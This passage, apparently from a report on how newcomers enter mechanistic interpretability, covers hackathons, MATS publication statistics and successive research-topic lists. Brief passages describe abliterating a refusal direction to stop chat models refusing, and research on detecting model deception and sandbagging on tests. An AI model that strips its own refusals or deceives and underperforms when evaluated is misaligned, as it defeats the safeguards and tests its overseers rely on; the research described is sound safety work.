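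The neuron's output weights explain its effect. Their dot product with the vector for "an" is larger than with the vector for any other token, and no other neuron in the model has a larger product with "an". Nanda's one-layer neuron problem uses the same calculation, w_out · u_t. Miller and Neo acknowledge that later layers could cancel the neuron's direct effect.

They also needed to check that the neuron did the same thing outside their fruit-tree prompts. On about 10 million tokens of varied text, "an" was the model's top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always at the highest activations. This is good evidence that the neuron's role is general. But GPT-2 Large made "an" its top prediction only 1,500 times in text where the word occurred 12,000 times, so the neuron contributes to a prediction that the model usually fails to make.

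The search for similar neurons had mixed results. The neuron that best matched "though" also predicted "however". A stricter search, which required the neuron and the token to be each other's best match, produced five strongly correlated pairs.

Nanda's comments on the original entry probably improved the forum post. He found the patching persuasive and the other evidence weaker, and suggested examining the neuron on other text and measuring its direct effect on the logits. The post includes both analyses. The project's original question remained open. Patching suggested that information about "apple" reaches the end of the prompt around layer 26, but Miller and Neo found no single layer responsible for activating the neuron. Five people rated the hackathon entry, which averaged 4.4 out of 5 for interpretability but 2.8 for relevance to safety, where it ranked 11th of 15.

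### What a month adds to a weekend

Miller and Neo identified one neuron and its effect on the output. Hanna and colleagues traced information from the start year to the prediction, tested the whole circuit in both directions and found prompts on which the model misuses it. They had more time, which explains some of the difference, but REMIX also gave Hanna and Liu a supervisor who had already helped map a circuit in the same model. Hanna had also co-written an earlier study of whether models use the information that researchers can extract from them.

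The greater-than paper also took longer than a month. Hanna developed and ran the final set of experiments, and Redwood continued to provide computing and travel support after the program ended. Although the paper credits REMIX with many of its "ideas, techniques, and collaborations", it is a poor guide to what a complete beginner could finish in four weeks.

The hackathon projects that went furthest continued after the weekend, as Quirke's work on addition did. At another hackathon in 2023, StefanHex and Hobbhahn worked on networks that the researcher Stephen Casper had set as reverse-engineering challenges. After adding further tests, including causal scrubbing, they published a confirmed solution to one of the challenges in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). By November 2024, entrants were also working with large models. *Apart Hackathon* (2024) used tools from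 the company Goodfire to test whether SAE features in a large language model could help identify harmful prompts.

Nobody has published the number of hackathon entries that became papers. On the January event page, five teams apparently said they wanted to work towards publication, eight said maybe and two said no. Miller and Neo were among those who said maybe. *Alignment Jam* (Kran, 2023) lists forum posts that came from the hackathons, but not the entries that went no further.

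The organisers asked November participants how likely they were to work on interpretability, and the average answer rose from 52.5% to 60%. Only 28 people answered, and the organisers' results posts include no later survey of what participants went on to do. Redwood has published neither a similar survey for REMIX nor the number of participants, so even a full list of REMIX papers would not be enough to calculate a success rate.

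## The MATS mentorship program and its publication record

MATS is a research fellowship that began in late 2021. It surveys its alumni and tracks their publications, so its results are easier to check than those of REMIX or the hackathons. The name once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Fellows work on many areas of AI safety, including interpretability.

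### Mentors, a research phase and an extension

Each mentor runs a stream, a small group of fellows who work on that mentor's research agenda. The main program, or research phase, lasts 12 weeks and takes place in Berkeley and London. Most fellows have worked from Berkeley, according to MATS's *Winter 2026* page. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, a web page from August 2026 or later, lists the funding for fellows as $1,250 a week for living expenses and $2,000 a week for computing. Fellows also get housing and a research manager, who helps them define their project and keep it moving.

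Most fellows do an independent project and agree on its scope with their mentor in the early weeks, according to *Applying to MATS*. They write a proposal or research plan and present a poster at a symposium at the end.

The 12-week main program is often too short to finish a paper, so MATS also funds an extension of six to 12 months. In its call for applicants to the winter 2026 round, MATS said that 75 of the previous round's 98 researchers were continuing. In MATS's follow-up on the spring 2024 extension, which lasted four months, fellows generally said that by the end of the main program they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results.

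About 75% of the 36 people in that extension published something, counting blog posts and code. MATS gave two figures for the share who had a peer-reviewed paper. According to its summary, 57% of those who published had a paper accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of the group, but according to the body of its account, 57% of the whole group had a peer-reviewed paper.

Interpretability was the largest subject in the winter 2023–24 round, featuring in 52% of fellows' final presentations. MATS planned to reduce that share and has since advertised tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations (MATS, 2026). It now groups interpretability with evaluations, AI control and other experimental work in an empirical track, so the track's size does not show how many fellows work on interpretability.

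### How Nanda chooses eight people

Nanda has mentored in MATS for several years and selects his fellows mainly by judging how they do research. As of August 2025, each applicant had to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two more hours writing a summary. Nanda wanted them to clearly explain a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. He encouraged applicants to use language models and gave them a large file of reading, including ARENA tutorials, to load into one.

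About 32 applicants then enter a paid, five-week online phase. They spend three weeks part-time on preparation, which includes reading and small projects, and two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda takes about eight of them into the research phase, based largely on the sprint. Those selected work in pairs again, and each pair meets with him for 90 minutes a week while writing a paper. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same numbers for the round that ended in August 2026.

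About three quarters of the people who reach the online phase therefore don't continue with Nanda. MATS promises them a $4,800 stipend for their time and encourages them to reapply, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page. Some find another mentor. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now mentors, interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page. In the summer 2025 round, five people who had done only the online phase found other mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

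Nanda's choices differ from those of MATS's central application process, which scored applicants for the first time in summer 2026. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of his trainees who also went through that process:

| Group | People | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's trainees who passed the central second stage | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Nanda's trainees who failed it | 14 | 8 (57%) |
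| Other empirical applicants who failed it and got no exemption | 892 | 0 |

Mentors were just as likely to want these trainees whether or not they had passed the central stage. If MATS had relied on its central scores alone, it would have lost eight of the 13 trainees whom mentors ranked. But Nanda may have ranked some of the eight after seeing five weeks of their work, so the table is not independent evidence that the central scores were wrong.

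Many, but not all, of the people he takes are new to interpretability. In the summer 2025 round, five of his eight fellows had little experience with it. His four most recent groups at that point included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and nine people who were doing or had just finished a PhD in machine learning.

### What the stream has published

By his own count, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years by August 2025 and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, including the one on copy suppression. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences. Seven alumni were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, including Conmy, who led a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind. Two others led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. The current stream page, MATS's *Neel Nanda*, lists the number of people he has worked with as about 60 in one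 place and about 50 in another.

Nanda also said that his typical fellow publishes at least one paper at a top conference as joint first author. As a rough check, if a different pair of fellows led each of the 15 conference papers, 30 of the 50 people, or 60%, would have led one. The share would be lower if some fellows led more than one, and it could rise later because many of the 30 papers were still in peer review.

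ML Anthology lists 46 publications under Nanda's name, which give some idea of when his collaborators moved on from GPT-2 and toy models. The table below counts each project once, under its latest conference or journal version if it has one, and omits a 2022 paper on imitation learning and a review of open problems. This leaves 34 projects.

A project counts as "toy or GPT-2" if its title names such a model or its subject is a small network trained on an artificial task. It counts as "larger" if it used a model bigger than the GPT-2 family, or if its title concerns something GPT-2 cannot do, such as refusing requests, holding a chat or interpreting images. The remaining projects can't be classified from their titles. The last column separately counts titles that mention sparse autoencoders or the closely related transcoders and crosscoders.

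| Year | Projects | Toy or GPT-2 | Larger | Unclear from title | Sparse autoencoders and relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 2025 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 2026 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **34** | **3** | **9** | **22** | **11** |

The change seems to have happened in 2024 and 2025, but 22 of the 34 titles are unclear, and some of those projects may have used GPT-2. Papers also come out months or more after the research. The list covers all of Nanda's work, including papers with his colleagues at DeepMind, but omits the copy suppression paper. The timing has some support from his stream page, where he writes that he has done less basic science since mid-2024, when he became more pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models.

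One paper from the transition used both a small model and a larger one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, which MATS lists among the work of its summer 2024 round, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda changed how a sparse autoencoder decides which features to keep. A common design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every token. BatchTopK fixes only the average number, so a complicated token can have more features than a simple one. In this invented example, both methods keep an average of two:

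| Token | Feature strengths | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 6, 1 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 6 |
| B | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 2 | 5 |

TopK discards a feature of strength 6 from token A but keeps one of strength 2 for token B. BatchTopK keeps the four strongest features across both tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 small and Google's larger Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. GPT-2 small was still useful for testing a method, but the researchers no longer relied on it alone.

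For other questions GPT-2 would not do at all. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 conference paper on Nanda's list, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied how models refuse harmful requests. GPT-2 only continues text, so it has no refusals to study. Arditi and colleagues found that they could stop openly available chat models from refusing by removing one direction from their activations. If x is an activation vector and r is a direction of length 1, removing r means replacing x with:

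x − (x · r) r

The result has no component along r, and everything at right angles to r is unchanged. Nanda said the finding prompted projects at several frontier companies, including a paper from Meta on preventing the attack.

In early 2025, Nanda recommended in *MATS applications research directions I'm currently excited*, a list of suggested topics for applicants, that they study models that reason at length before answering. He thought small ones, such as a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, were easy enough to study. That version is still about 12 times the size of GPT-2 small.

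Others in MATS also continued to use toy models. In the summer 2024 round, Wu, Jaburi and Drori worked with Jason Gross on networks with one hidden layer that learn group operations, such as combining two ways of reordering five objects. Nanda had co-written a 2023 paper on the same kind of network. Wu and colleagues tried to turn an explanation of the network into a proof of its accuracy. They could prove from their explanation that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate, and checking the proof was three times faster than testing every input. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, so even a peer-reviewed explanation of a toy model could leave out a lot.

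### Papers per fellow

MATS regularly updates its totals, and most of the figures have a date or can be dated from the page.

| Date | Researchers | Papers | Papers per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Not given | More than 115 | – |
| By January 2026 | 446 | More than 150 | 0.34 |
| June 2026 | More than 500 | More than 200 | About 0.40 |
| August 2026 or later | 631 | More than 220 | 0.35 |

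The January figures come from MATS's call for applicants to its summer 2026 round. They cover every area of AI safety, not just interpretability.

The ratio of papers to fellows, about a third, doesn't show what share of fellows published. If ten fellows produce four papers, the ratio is 0.4 whether a different pair wrote each paper, in which case eight fellows have published, or the same pair wrote all four, in which case only two have. Both patterns occur in Nanda's list. Bussmann, Leask or both co-authored five separate projects, while a single paper on testing sparse autoencoders has 15 authors. New fellows also count toward the total number of fellows as soon as they join, long before they could have finished a paper.

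### An analysis with no named author

A set of 31 analyses of MATS's internal records gives the number of fellows who published. The index, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 but has no named author. Whoever produced the analyses had access to applications, mentors' evaluations and alumni surveys, so they probably worked at or for MATS. Technical notes about saving things to "project memory" suggest that an AI system did part of the work.

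The written conclusions are not always reliable. In the alumni survey, MATS concludes that people credited the program with connections and credentials more often than with skills. But in the table beside that conclusion, research or technical skill comes first with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger résumé (30) and professional connections (24). MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, although its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The analysis of Nanda's trainees describes those who failed the central stage as clearly below a cutoff of 0.00, but gives their average score as 2.12.

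The employment figures also look doubtful. All four survey respondents whose last round was the spring 2024 extension were counted as working at both an AI safety organisation and a frontier AI company. Yet when MATS followed up about five months after that extension ended, it found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier company and done so. People may have changed jobs since, but the overlap suggests that the labels don't describe the categories accurately.

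The publication counts are more believable, partly because one of them can be checked. The publication tracker lists 96 people from the summer 2025 round, 75 of whom continued to the extension, and MATS had separately announced that 75 of 98 were continuing.

### How many fellows published

MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the tracker's results by round. Each person appears once, under the last phase they joined, so people who continued to an extension are listed separately from those who stopped after the research phase. Each cell below gives the number of people with at least one publication.

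| Round | Research phase only | Continued to extension | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 | – | 14% |

By May 2026, 215 of 382 fellows (56%) had at least one publication. The winter 2026 fellows had had little time to finish any work. Among fellows from the four earlier rounds, 203 of 295 (69%) had published.

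The tracker lists 51 of the 63 people who took part in the winter 2023–24 round, and probably only some of the missing 12 moved to a later round. It is meant to measure publications after the program, but the stated rule requires only that the tracker contain at least one publication, so some earlier papers may be included.

Of the fellows in those four rounds who continued to an extension, 75% published, compared with 59% of those who did not. The extra months of funding probably helped. But fellows had to apply for the extension and some were turned down, so the two groups may have differed before it began.

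MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 gives a similar result. It had 123 respondents, 106 of whom belonged to rounds with application data. The published table contains percentages, from which it is possible to recover the counts:

| Round | Respondents | Any publication | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
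| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 22 | 9 |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 12 | 6 |
| **Total** | **106** | **68 (64%)** | **35 (33%)** |

The summer 2025 respondents had just finished the research phase or were still in it. Among the other respondents, 77% reported a publication and 40% reported a paper at a top conference. The analysis counts a missing answer as "no", so these figures may be slightly too low.

A larger problem is that people chose whether to respond. Alumni who are doing well are probably more willing to fill in a survey about their careers, and the index advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound. The possible error is large. Ignoring summer 2023, which the tracker doesn't cover, 61 of 96 respondents had published. The tracker has 295 people from the same rounds, so about 199 did not respond. If none of them had published, or if all of them had, the true share would be:

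lowest: 61 / 295 = 21%

highest: (61 + 199) / 295 = 88%

The survey alone therefore can't show whether most fellows published. The tracker can narrow this range because it doesn't depend on who replied. For the three rounds from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25, 78% of survey respondents had published, compared with 73% of everyone in the tracker. Respondents seem to have published slightly more than other fellows, even though the tracker includes papers from several more months. For summer 2025, the figures were 36% in the survey and 59% in the tracker. The extra months probably explain most of that difference.

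The survey is better treated as an estimate for autumn 2025 than as a firm upper bound. Neither source gives separate results for interpretability, so the share of interpretability fellows who published could be higher or lower.

### Would they have published anyway?

The effect of MATS on publication is the difference between the share of fellows who published, about two thirds, and the share who would have published without the program. If half would have published anyway, MATS raised the share by 19 percentage points, but if 65% would have, it raised it by four.

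MATS picks people who are likely to do well. It accepted 15% of 429 applicants for winter 2023–24. For summer 2025 it had 98 participants from 1,454 completed applications, or about 7%. For summer 2026 it made offers to about 120 of 2,210 applicants, or about 5%.

Information from before the program also helps predict which fellows will publish. The analysis of the tracker used it to rank fellows by their chance of publishing. Given one fellow who published and one who did not, the ranking put the one who published higher 72–78% of the time, depending on the round, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis tested each ranking on the same fellows it had used to build it. In the summer 2025 and winter 2026 rounds, the best single predictor was a score for the applicant's previous publications, and people who had published before tended to publish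 again.

Fellows' own plans support the same conclusion. At the start of the winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked them what they would have done that winter without the program. Twenty-four percent said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. So over a third might have done related research anyway, though probably with less help. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. Nanda reported that the median participant in his online phase thought it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. That is encouraging, but participants can only guess at the alternative.

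In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors who answered a survey said that taking another fellow would slow their own projects. Some fellows' papers therefore replaced papers that their mentors would have written, and a full account of the program's effect would subtract those unwritten papers.

MATS's figures would be much more informative if it also tracked what rejected applicants went on to publish. The analysis of Nanda's trainees compares which applicants mentors wanted, not what those applicants later published. Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would overstate MATS's effect, because most of those applicants had weaker applications. The fairest comparison would be between the last people accepted and the first turned away. ARENA's staff made this kind of comparison but did not publish it. In summer 2026 MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list, which is enough for a rough test.

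MATS's own data suggest that applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff may be fairly similar. A programming test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. In three rounds, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Selection near the cutoff is therefore partly luck, which is useful because it makes the two groups more alike.

The comparison would still need care because rejected applicants often reapply. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 summer 2026 applicants, about 26% of the total, who had applied before. Someone rejected in one round may be a fellow in the next, so researchers would have to group people by the first decision they received and follow both groups for the same length of time.

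One could also compare the eight people Nanda takes into his stream's research phase with the strongest of the 24 or so he does not. Both groups have passed the same research task and completed the same five weeks of training. But Nanda helps some of those he doesn't take write up their sprints, and some join other streams, so the comparison would measure only what his research phase adds to the training.

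## The lists and guides that followed, 2024 to 2026

MATS fellows can ask a mentor what to work on, but people outside such programs depend on published lists and guides. In mid-2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own list because, it wrote, many of the ideas in Nanda's 2022 list no longer matched what some researchers saw as the frontier, though that list had been very useful to people entering the field. A commenter agreed and added "Zero offence taken", so the commenter was probably Nanda.

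### Apollo's 46 project ideas

When Apollo's team planned its next projects after finishing several others, it had more ideas than it could pursue. It published 46 of them, labelled each with its proposer's name, and invited interested readers to get in touch. Unlike Nanda, the team did not grade them by difficulty, so beginners had to judge for themselves what they could manage.

Half of the ideas (23) are about improving or understanding sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. At least seven of the others use one of these methods.

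The next table compares the models the two lists call for. The counting rule is roughly the one used earlier for the 2022 list, except that the first row also includes any language model Apollo describes as small.

| Model | 2022 list | Apollo's list |
|---|---|---|
| Toy or very small model | 35% | 7 ideas (15%) |
| GPT-2 scale | 16% | 3 ideas (7%) |
| Larger language model | 2% | 0 |
| Other kinds of network, such as image or audio models | 11% | 4 ideas (9%) |
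| No particular model | 36% | 32 ideas (70%) |

The share of projects on small models fell from about half to less than a quarter, mainly because most of Apollo's ideas are about a method and don't specify a kind of model. Of the 14 that do, 10 (71%) specify a small one, compared with 80% in the 2022 list. No idea names a language model larger than GPT-2.

The ambition of the small-model projects changed more. Lucius Bushnaq proposed trying to understand a whole toy language model, such as one of the TinyStories models, which were trained on simple children's stories. The researcher would write ordinary Python code for every rule they could find in the weights, including induction heads and rules that predict a token from the few before it, then compare the code's predictions with the model's. This is a much harder test than explaining one neuron, because anything the researcher has missed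 lowers the score.

Another idea was to look for pairs of sparse autoencoder features that point in opposite directions. A feature can't take negative values, so if a model stores hot and cold as the two ends of one line, the autoencoder needs two features to represent it. The first answer came from a commenter with access to GPT-4's internals, which outsiders don't have. In a sparse autoencoder with 256,000 features trained on GPT-4, only 286 features, about 0.1%, had a nearly opposite partner (a cosine similarity below −0.9, where −1 means exactly opposite). A newcomer could still try this on GPT-2.

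### A review by 29 researchers

In January 2025, Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and 27 co-authors, including Nanda and Conmy, released *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long review of the field. It is a separate work from the 2022 list, though Kunvar's online copy of that list has the same title. The peer-reviewed version appeared later that year in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

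The review has three parts. The first covers methods, including ways to divide a network into components, describe what each one does and check the description. The second covers applications, including monitoring AI systems, controlling them and predicting what they will do in new situations. The third covers social questions, such as how regulators could use interpretability and how companies might exaggerate its progress. In one example, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK House of Lords in 2023 that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, a claim Sharkey and colleagues call false.

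One of the problems with methods is that sparse autoencoders leave too much out. An autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of feature directions, with something left over:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Each d is the direction of a feature and each f is its strength. To measure how much the error matters, researchers drop it and run the rest of the model on the reconstruction alone. With an autoencoder of 16 million features, this made GPT-4's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with 10% as much computing power. In GPT-2 small, another group found that performance on a task fell by 10% when they trained the autoencoder on text from that task, and by 40% when they trained it on general text.

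A larger autoencoder would leave out less, but it would take more compute to train, and in the extreme case each feature would describe a single input and explain nothing. Researchers can also keep the error as an extra part of a circuit, but that part contains everything they have failed to explain. Sharkey and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because much of the error can be predicted from x with a linear formula. This suggests that the autoencoders miss something systematic, which a better method might recover.

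One idea on Apollo Research's list addresses a possible cause. Training penalises large errors in the activations, but a model may depend heavily on a direction in which its activations are small. In the invented example below, the model multiplies anything along direction A by 0.1 and anything along direction B by 4 when it computes a logit.

| | Error along A | Error along B | Squared error | Change in the logit |
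|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| Autoencoder 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

Training would favour the second autoencoder because its squared error is lower, even though it disturbs the logit 20 times as much. Bushnaq suggested rescaling the activations first, so that each direction counts according to its effect on the model's output.

One problem in the part on applications is how to detect deception from a model's activations. Developers mostly test models by reading what they write, which may not reveal that a model is misleading users or deliberately doing badly on a test. Signs of deception in the activations could help, but a feature that is active when a model deceives someone may also be active when it recognises deception, for example in a story. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a detector could be useful even if it flags both.

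For example, suppose a model deceives the user in 100 of 100,000 conversations. A detector flags 90 of these, along with 1,000 others in which deception is only the topic. Only about 8% of the flags are correct, but a reviewer now has 1,090 conversations to check instead of 100,000. The 10 missed cases are harder to deal with, because in practice nobody would know how many there were.

Neither problem resembles the A-grade exercises of 2022. Someone who trains a model to sort numbers knows the right answer for every input and can tell when an explanation fails. The review gives no difficulty grades, starter notebooks or recommended models, and its larger questions, such as what a "feature" is, could occupy researchers for years. A newcomer could work on a small part of one, such as measuring how much a published autoencoder leaves out on one type of text, but would have to define that part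 alone or with a mentor.

Sharkey and colleagues would also like researchers to study a few standard models, much as biologists study fruit flies and mice. A good candidate would be open, cheap to run and representative of other models, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starts. GPT-2 and the small networks that do modular addition meet only some of these criteria. Sharkey and colleagues warn that work on toy models may encourage methods that fail in the situations that matter for safety. They say the same of narrow tasks in larger models, so replacing GPT-2 with a bigger model would not be enough.

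### The case for small reasoning models

Nanda's early 2025 list of topics for MATS applicants came out a month after the review and was much shorter. He was less excited about sparse autoencoders than in previous rounds and put reasoning models first. Their long written chains of thought seemed to make them much more capable, and researchers knew very little about how these models worked.

Small reasoning models had just become available. Developers had distilled DeepSeek's large reasoning model r1 by training smaller models, including the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, to imitate it. Nanda thought the larger distilled versions would give better results but doubted that anyone needed the full r1. He also noted that the most interesting safety-related behaviours tend to occur in the largest models, such as Llama 405B, but advised inexperienced people against running those.

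One of his questions was what happens when a model solves a hard maths problem. It might make steady progress, or it might keep trying things until it happens to find the key idea. A simple experiment is to keep the first few lines of a chain of thought, delete the rest and have the model finish it again many times. For each cut-off point k:

success rate at k = correct final answers / number of continuations from line k

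The invented success rates below show what each account predicts for a single chain of thought with 20 lines.

| Lines kept | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the key idea by luck in line 12 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Makes steady progress | 30% | 45% | 60% | 80% | 95% |

This takes little technical skill, and one commenter thought almost anyone could start. Interpreting the results is harder. With 50 continuations at each point and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a rise from 45% to 55% could easily be chance. Averaging over many problems would also be a mistake, because if the key idea comes in line 4 of one solution and line 17 of another, the average rises gradually even when each solution has a sudden jump.

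Nanda's other topics included what changes inside a model during fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and what a model infers about the person it is talking to. He also wanted people to test interpretability methods against simpler alternatives on practical tasks. In his examples, sparse autoencoders had done worse than those alternatives at removing knowledge from a model and at detecting concepts in difficult cases.

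### The September 2025 guide

Nanda's guide for newcomers, from September 2025, is mainly about how to learn research, and it has a definite timetable.

| Stage | Time | What he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | At most a month, or about 200 working hours | Build a transformer, learn the main techniques and do selected ARENA exercises |
| Mini-projects | Two to four weeks, with 1–5 days for each project | Practise running experiments and interpreting them, without worrying about originality |
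| Longer projects | Sprints of one to two weeks | Review each sprint, and change project unless it is going very well |

The short projects partly let beginners avoid the hardest skill, which is coming up with good research ideas. Nanda thinks that people need months of feedback to learn this skill, but only minutes or hours to find out whether an experiment works. He therefore tells beginners to borrow an idea, for instance by repeating a published result and extending it. His suggestions include Arditi and colleagues' study of refusal, and a set of models that other researchers trained to keep a word secret. The beginner tries as many methods as possible to discover the word, and can check the answer.

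GPT-2 small still has a place in the first stage. Nanda wants beginners to be able to program activation patching and a few other techniques on a model like it. In one exercise, they record its activations on 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and calculate:

v = average activation on happy prompts − average activation on sad prompts

They then add a multiple of v to the model's residual stream while it generates text, and ask another language model to rate how happy the text is. They need to try several multiples because the effect depends heavily on which one they use.

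His default model for research in September 2025 was Qwen3, a family of open models in many sizes that can answer with or without a chain of thought. He considered Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 decent alternatives for work that doesn't need reasoning. He advised against mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because their total size makes them expensive to run. He recommended TransformerLens for "small" models of up to 9 billion parameters, about 73 times the size of GPT-2 small. A beginner can start in Colab but will soon need to rent a better graphics card.

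Nanda no longer recommends research on toy models trained to do algorithmic tasks, including the kind he once studied. He thinks researchers have already shown that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he considers them too artificial for more detailed findings to apply elsewhere. Most of the recorded work on the first 98 problems of his 2022 list was on algorithmic tasks. He also thinks finding another circuit is no longer enough unless it reveals something less obvious about the model.

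He thinks small improvements to sparse autoencoders, including those in papers he co-wrote, are also a fashion that is nearly over. By that standard, some of Apollo's ideas were out of date in little more than a year. He still recommends sparse autoencoders as a tool for investigating behaviour that nobody understands yet, and he is interested in very different ways of dividing up a network. None of this applies to beginners' first mini-projects, which he expects them to throw away.

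Nanda's preferences follow from his view that fully reverse-engineering a model is now basically hopeless. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's move towards problems with measurable results on current models.

Much of the guide is about AI assistants. Nanda tells beginners to use them heavily, because he thinks the best ones already know more about interpretability than a beginner does. For learning, such as doing the ARENA exercises, he advises people to write the code themselves and use the assistant only as a tutor. For research projects, he suggests letting it write much of the code, then rewriting the most important experiments by hand before publishing, in case it made a mistake.

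Assistants also tend to praise whatever the user shows them. Nanda suggests pretending that someone else wrote the work and asking for harsh criticism. He also suggests asking several models the same question, because they are less likely to invent the same false answer. He expected his advice on particular assistants to go out of date quickly.

### Program calls for 2026

MATS's call for its summer 2026 program, which had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, gives some idea of what mentors wanted newcomers to study. It names no particular model for interpretability projects. Nanda's stream was for problems that people can study "on today's models" and that matter for making much more capable AI safe. His examples were detecting deception, explaining why a model took a worrying action, and preventing models from realising they are being tested. Fellows could look inside the model, or read and edit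 its chain of thought if that was more useful.

Conmy asked his fellows to evaluate interpretability techniques on safety problems and compare them with simpler methods. This was a considerable change in what counted as a good project, since the IOI study, which he had co-written, aimed to explain how GPT-2 small does a harmless task. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, offered a more theoretical alternative. It wanted mathematically strong fellows to help develop a systematic way of explaining what neural networks do.

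People who get into a mentorship program may not need a public list at all, because mentors propose projects to them. In one large group of mentors, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood and other organisations pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. Applicants can learn much less about the projects, because most are not in the call for applications.

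### An old problem beside a new one

The 2022 list included an A-grade problem on whether the IOI circuit also appears in Stanford's copies of GPT-2. The table compares this problem with the 2025 question about chains of thought. Its running costs are estimates for one sentence and one maths problem.

| | IOI in another GPT-2 (2022) | Regenerating a chain of thought (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A copy of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters | Distilled Qwen, with 1.5 billion parameters |
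| Memory for the weights | 0.5 GB at four bytes per parameter | 3 GB at two bytes per parameter |
| Computation | 144 patched runs of 15 tokens, or 2,160 tokens | 250 continuations of 1,000 tokens, or 250,000 tokens |
| Method | Patch each attention head | Delete part of the text and let the model continue |
| Test of success | Whether heads with the same roles appear | Whether the success rate jumps or rises gradually |

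The newer experiment runs about 116 times as many tokens through a model 12 times as large. If the computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, the experiment needs about 1,400 times as much computation. That is still manageable, because a graphics card that generates 2,000 tokens a second would need about two minutes for each maths problem, or three and a half hours for 100.

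The methods differ more than the budgets do. Patching compares two runs that each predict one token, so the researcher can follow a signal from one head to another. A reasoning model generates thousands of tokens partly at random, and each token affects everything after it. Nanda thinks this makes many existing interpretability techniques hard to apply. The regeneration experiment avoids the difficulty by not using the model's internals, so it can show which lines are important but not how the model produced them.

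A beginner on the IOI problem can compare each head with a detailed published circuit. The chain-of-thought problem has correct maths answers but no published circuit, so the beginner has to decide how large a jump would count as evidence of a lucky find. The distilled Qwen is a much smaller imitation of r1, so a clear result in it would still need testing in larger reasoning models, just as results from GPT-2 small needed testing in larger language models.

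## Which findings from small models held in larger ones

Researchers have tested a few results from small models in this way. The four below can show that findings sometimes carry over to larger models, as Nanda predicted in 2022. Because they are among the field's most famous results, they can't show how often an ordinary finding carries over.

| Finding | Model it came from | Largest model in the tests below |
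|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Two-layer, attention-only | 13 billion parameters |
| Addition by rotation | One-layer, trained only to add | 8 billion |
| The IOI circuit | GPT-2 small, 124 million | 2.8 billion |
| Sparse autoencoders | One-layer language model | 9 billion, in a test of practical use |

### Induction heads and two kinds of in-context learning

Anthropic researchers found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for them in 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They used the random-sequence test that ARENA later taught, and also required a head to raise the logit of the token it attended to. Every model with more than one layer developed induction heads.

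Olsson and colleagues also had a bolder hypothesis, that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier text. They measured it by how much the model's loss falls between an early token and a late one:

in-context learning = loss on the 50th token − loss on the 500th token

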